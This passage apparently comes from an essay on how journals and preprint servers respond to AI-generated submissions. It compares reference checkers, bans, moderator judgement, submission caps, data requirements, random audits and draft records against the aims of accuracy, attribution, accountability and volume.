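Tay ran a small test on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers. The checker matched 93 of them, 14 with small errors such as the wrong year. It flagged the other 7 as suspicious, but all were real works. Typical causes of these false alarms were a missing DOI, a changed title, or a badly formatted name. In one case, the software had cut the title "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen".

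If that rate of false alarms held at a journal, most flags would be wrong. Suppose 50 manuscripts have 40 references each, and 0.4 percent of the references are fabricated, about the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025. That makes 8 fabricated references and 1,992 real ones. A checker that catches all 8 and wrongly flags 7 percent of the real ones would produce about 147 flags, 139 of them false. At three minutes per flag, a person would need more than seven hours to check them all, or about nine minutes per manuscript.

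Tay's sample was small and came from two tools, one of which had left out several DOIs, so the rate at a journal could be quite different. Whatever the rate, a flag should start an inquiry and not end one. The simplest inquiry is to send the flagged references back to the author and ask for a link or a scan of each. This takes her a few minutes if the works exist, and it moves the work of checking to the person who chose the references.

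Checking references before publication would have caught some embarrassing cases. Tay cites a Springer Nature book on machine learning, which the publisher retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and a journal article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist. GPTZero, which sells a reference checker and a text detector, used the checker to find more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers that the 2025 NeurIPS conference had already accepted. Several free programs run on an editor's own computer, so a journal can check references without sending the manuscript to anyone.

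A reference checker can't tell whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. It also relies on databases, and Tay warns that these could absorb fake papers as models produce more of them. Fabricated references may become rarer even if journals do nothing, because many academic search tools first retrieve real papers, label each one, and let the model cite only those labels. A script then compares the labels in the draft with the retrieved papers and makes the model try again if one doesn't match. Checking whether a paper supports a claim is harder. Tay mentions newer programs such as SemanticCite, which compare each claim with the full text of the cited work, but he thinks no method can guarantee a faithful summary.

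### Longer exclusions at journals

Some journals threaten much longer bans than arXiv's. On 10 October 2026, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程) published a statement on fabricated references, which the journalist 岳怀让 summarised. The editors reject an unpublished paper that contains them and record the authors in a database of dishonest authors. If they have accepted the paper, they withdraw the acceptance. If they have published it, they retract it and delete it from their online platform. They refuse submissions from all its authors to any of the society's journals for three to five years, or permanently. If necessary, they report the case in writing to the authors' employers and funders.

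For a researcher at a Chinese university, a letter to her employer may matter more than a ban from one society's journals, because she can still publish elsewhere. Deleting the paper seems like a mistake, because other authors may already have cited it, and a reader who follows the citation needs to see what the paper claimed and why the journal withdrew it.

The journal's definition of fabrication is also much broader than arXiv's. It includes inventing a work, citing a real work for something it does not contain in order to support an argument, listing many works that the authors never read, and citing a source directly when they know it only through someone else. All of these mislead readers, but the last two are common among honest academics. Editors would also find it very hard to prove that an author had not read a work. Enforcing the definition fully would mean excluding a good part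 of the profession, so the editors will presumably save it for flagrant cases, and authors will have to guess which cases those are.

### Human judgement at SocArXiv

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, lets its moderators judge the evidence and doesn't promise a rule that anyone could apply mechanically. In November 2025, it stopped accepting most papers about AI models to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy, which it released in March 2026. Its director, the sociologist Philip Cohen, explained that the moderators want to keep out fraudulent research and reduce the volume of LLM-generated content without spending long on each paper. They aim to be fair, but they "insist on making human judgments" and refuse to defer to automated systems. Authors can appeal, though Cohen promises only the moderators' best effort at handling the appeals.

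The engineering server engrXiv adapted this policy, and its AI policy lists warning signs such as implausible assumptions without evidence, untestable claims, and long discussions of methods and data that lead to no result. Moderators hold papers with these signs longer before deciding. They ban authors for fraud, plagiarism, misrepresentation or repeated violations, and they decide when an appeal is over.

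These signs describe empty papers, whoever wrote them. A moderator who looks for them can turn away a paper with forty perfect references and no substance, which arXiv's ban would never catch. Authors then have a much weaker defence, because they can disprove the claim that a reference doesn't exist but can only argue with a moderator who finds their assumptions facile. An independent researcher with an unusual style may lose that argument more often than a professor does. SocArXiv could test for this by having two moderators separately judge a sample of papers, with the authors' names hidden, and counting how often they disagree.

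### What an editor has to prove

A journal can penalize authors for faults visible in a paper or for using an AI tool, and an editor needs very different evidence for each.

To punish a fabricated reference, an editor has to show that the work does not exist. She searches for it, asks the author for a copy, and decides. Her decision doesn't depend on the author's first language, or on whether the author used a model or which one. To enforce a ban on LLM text, she has to show how the author produced the words, and a detector gives her only a probability. If the journal permits polishing, she also has to show that the model did more than polish.

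Many real rules fall between these two. A journal that punishes false disclosures has to prove both that the author used a model and that she denied it. When *Science Technology and Engineering* punishes authors for listing unread works, it has to prove that they didn't read them. Even arXiv's wording refers to unchecked output from a language model, so an author could in theory reply that she invented the reference herself. She would be admitting to something worse, but a journal can avoid the question of origin by forbidding all fabricated references, as the Chinese journal does.

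If journals punish only visible faults, a flawless paper will pass even if a model wrote every word. This may not trouble the editor of a chemistry journal. But the editors of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* want the author's own phrasing, and they can't check for that by looking for faults.

### Limits on how much an author may submit

arXiv's volunteers were struggling with numbers as well as faults. On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools and improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support requests. Dietterich,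 quoted by Gault (2026), blamed a fairly small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers and delay everyone else's.

According to 澎湃新闻, arXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, but an average of 1,345 arrived each day in September. By late October, nearly 4,000 were waiting, and Sigurðsson admitted that the limit was also slowing down good papers.

Total submissions still rose in the limit's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September. The rise was slower than over the summer, when monthly submissions went from about 30,000 to 40,000. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

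Co-authors can get around the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A group of five could still post ten papers a month. Counting every listed author would close this gap, but it would penalize people who contribute a little to many projects, such as a statistician who has ten papers a year, if several were ready in the same month.

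The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's submission limit in principle. Rejected submissions count towards it, and she argues that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Someone with automated laboratory equipment and AI agents may now finish a real study in days. This is a fair criticism of a permanent limit, but counting rejected papers is the most useful part of the rule. A weak paper now uses up one of two places even if it is rejected, so an author with five drafts has a reason to submit only the best. Language models had removed that reason by making each extra paper take almost no effort to write.

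SocArXiv allows one paper a week. According to 澎湃新闻, Cohen told *Nature* that authors sometimes have good reasons to upload three at once, but that several in quick succession are usually a sign of AI slop.

Limits on types of paper are cruder. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required proof of peer review for review articles and position papers because, according to 404 Media, it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them easy to produce with a model. Antoniak (2026) tested this reasoning in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* with two detection methods. Reviews contained LLM text more often than other papers, but other papers are so much more common that almost six times as many of them as reviews were LLM-generated. The rule could also remove half the papers in the section on computers and society, where scholars more often write reviews and essays.

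A single journal can copy arXiv's limit but benefits less from it, because an author limited to one submission a year can send her other papers to competing journals, whose referees then review them.

### Data, code and random audits

References are easy to check because they point to something outside the paper. Journals can make results easier to check too by requiring authors to deposit their data and code. An author who invents a percentage then runs a much greater risk of being caught, since anyone can recompute it. The American Economic Association goes further by having its data editor's team rerun authors' code before publication. Khalil suggested to *Nature* that preprint servers use software to test whether a paper's code reproduces its results.

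The requirement also works in fields without statistics. The history journal *Shilin* (史林) announced on 12 October 2026 that authors may not use AI to generate, restore or colour historical photographs, maps or archive pages, according to 岳怀让. Authors who enlarge or crop such an image must supply the original or the first scan if the editors ask. An editor can then compare the two images, which is much easier than deciding whether one looks artificial.

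But someone has to compare the paper with its data. If nobody opens a deposited data set, it protects readers only by making authors fear that somebody might. Patients' records often have to stay confidential, and carefully rerunning an analysis can take days. Open data also did nothing to stop the flood of formulaic papers from public health surveys, because their numbers came from real data that anyone could download.

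Random audits would limit the work of checking to a few papers. An editor would choose some accepted papers at random and check them thoroughly before publication. She could read the source passages for ten citations, rerun one table, and call an author to ask why a particular conclusion follows. The call would test whether the author can explain the paper, which no software does. Because the selection is random, no one would have to justify suspecting a particular author because of their English.

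Suppose a journal accepts 200 papers a year and audits 10 of them for eight hours each, or 80 hours in total. Each accepted author then has a 5 percent chance of an audit. In the earlier example, that is enough to make checking worth the author's time if the auditor finds the fault and the journal punishes it as heavily as it would after publication. If the journal quietly lets her fix the mistake, the deterrent mostly disappears, although readers still get a better paper.

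Audits would also show a journal how reliable its papers are, which few journals know. Ten clean audits would prove little, because as many as a quarter of the journal's papers could still have faults. Sixty clean audits would lower that limit to about 5 percent. Several journals from one publisher could pool their results to reach such numbers. Finding auditors would be harder, because referees already do too much unpaid work, so a publisher that wanted audits would probably have to pay for them.

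### Records of how a text was made

Elsevier advises authors to keep their prompts, the model's outputs and tracked changes, and Loi wants philosophers to publish similar records. Word processors can also save every version of a document, so an editor can see whether a section grew over three weeks or was pasted in all at once.

A record of a paper's drafts is the only measure discussed here that bears directly on who wrote the words, but it is easy to fake. An author can retype a chatbot's draft by hand over a few days, or ask the chatbot for five earlier versions. Reading the whole record will take an editor longer than reading the paper, and it may reveal private matters, such as a quarrel between co-authors.

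Records are most useful to an accused author. If a detector flags her paper, her drafts may be her only defence, so a journal can reasonably advise authors to keep them. It should be more cautious about treating a missing record as a sign of guilt, because many honest people write in a single file and save over it.

### How the measures compare

The table sets the measures against the four aims that recur in journals' policies.

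| Measure | Accuracy | Attribution | Accountability | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv's one-year ban | Catches invented references and leftover placeholders | No effect | Strong for those it catches, including co-authors | Keeps a few authors away for a year |
| Reference check before review | Catches most invented works; misses real works that don't support the claim | No effect | Author has to answer each flag | Lets editors reject some papers early |
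| Exclusion for three to five years | Same visible faults, plus unread or misused sources if editors can prove them | Slight | Strongest, since employers and funders may hear of it | Small |
| Moderators' judgement (SocArXiv) | Catches empty or implausible papers; misses plausible invented data | Slight; encourages honest disclosure | Weak, because authors can't easily refute it | Fewer papers appear, but moderators still read them all |
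| Submission limits | Indirect, if authors send their best work | No effect | No effect | Direct, but co-authors can take turns |
| Required data and code | Exposes invented or miscalculated numbers if someone looks | No effect | Gives readers something to question | No effect on formulaic papers |
| Random audits | Can reach any fault, in a few papers | Tests whether authors understand their work | Strong | Adds work |
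| Writing records | Little | Most direct, but easy to fake | Helps wrongly accused authors | Adds work if editors read them |

The measures that improve accuracy most take less time than they seem to. At nine minutes per manuscript, a journal with 1,000 submissions a year would spend about 150 hours on reference checks, and less if authors dealt with the flags. Ten audits would add 80 hours. If refereeing a paper takes 20 hours in all, as in the earlier example, the checks and audits together would take about as long as refereeing a dozen papers. The attribution column has the fewest entries, and more money would add little to it, because an author who wants to hide how she wrote a paper controls nearly all the evidence.
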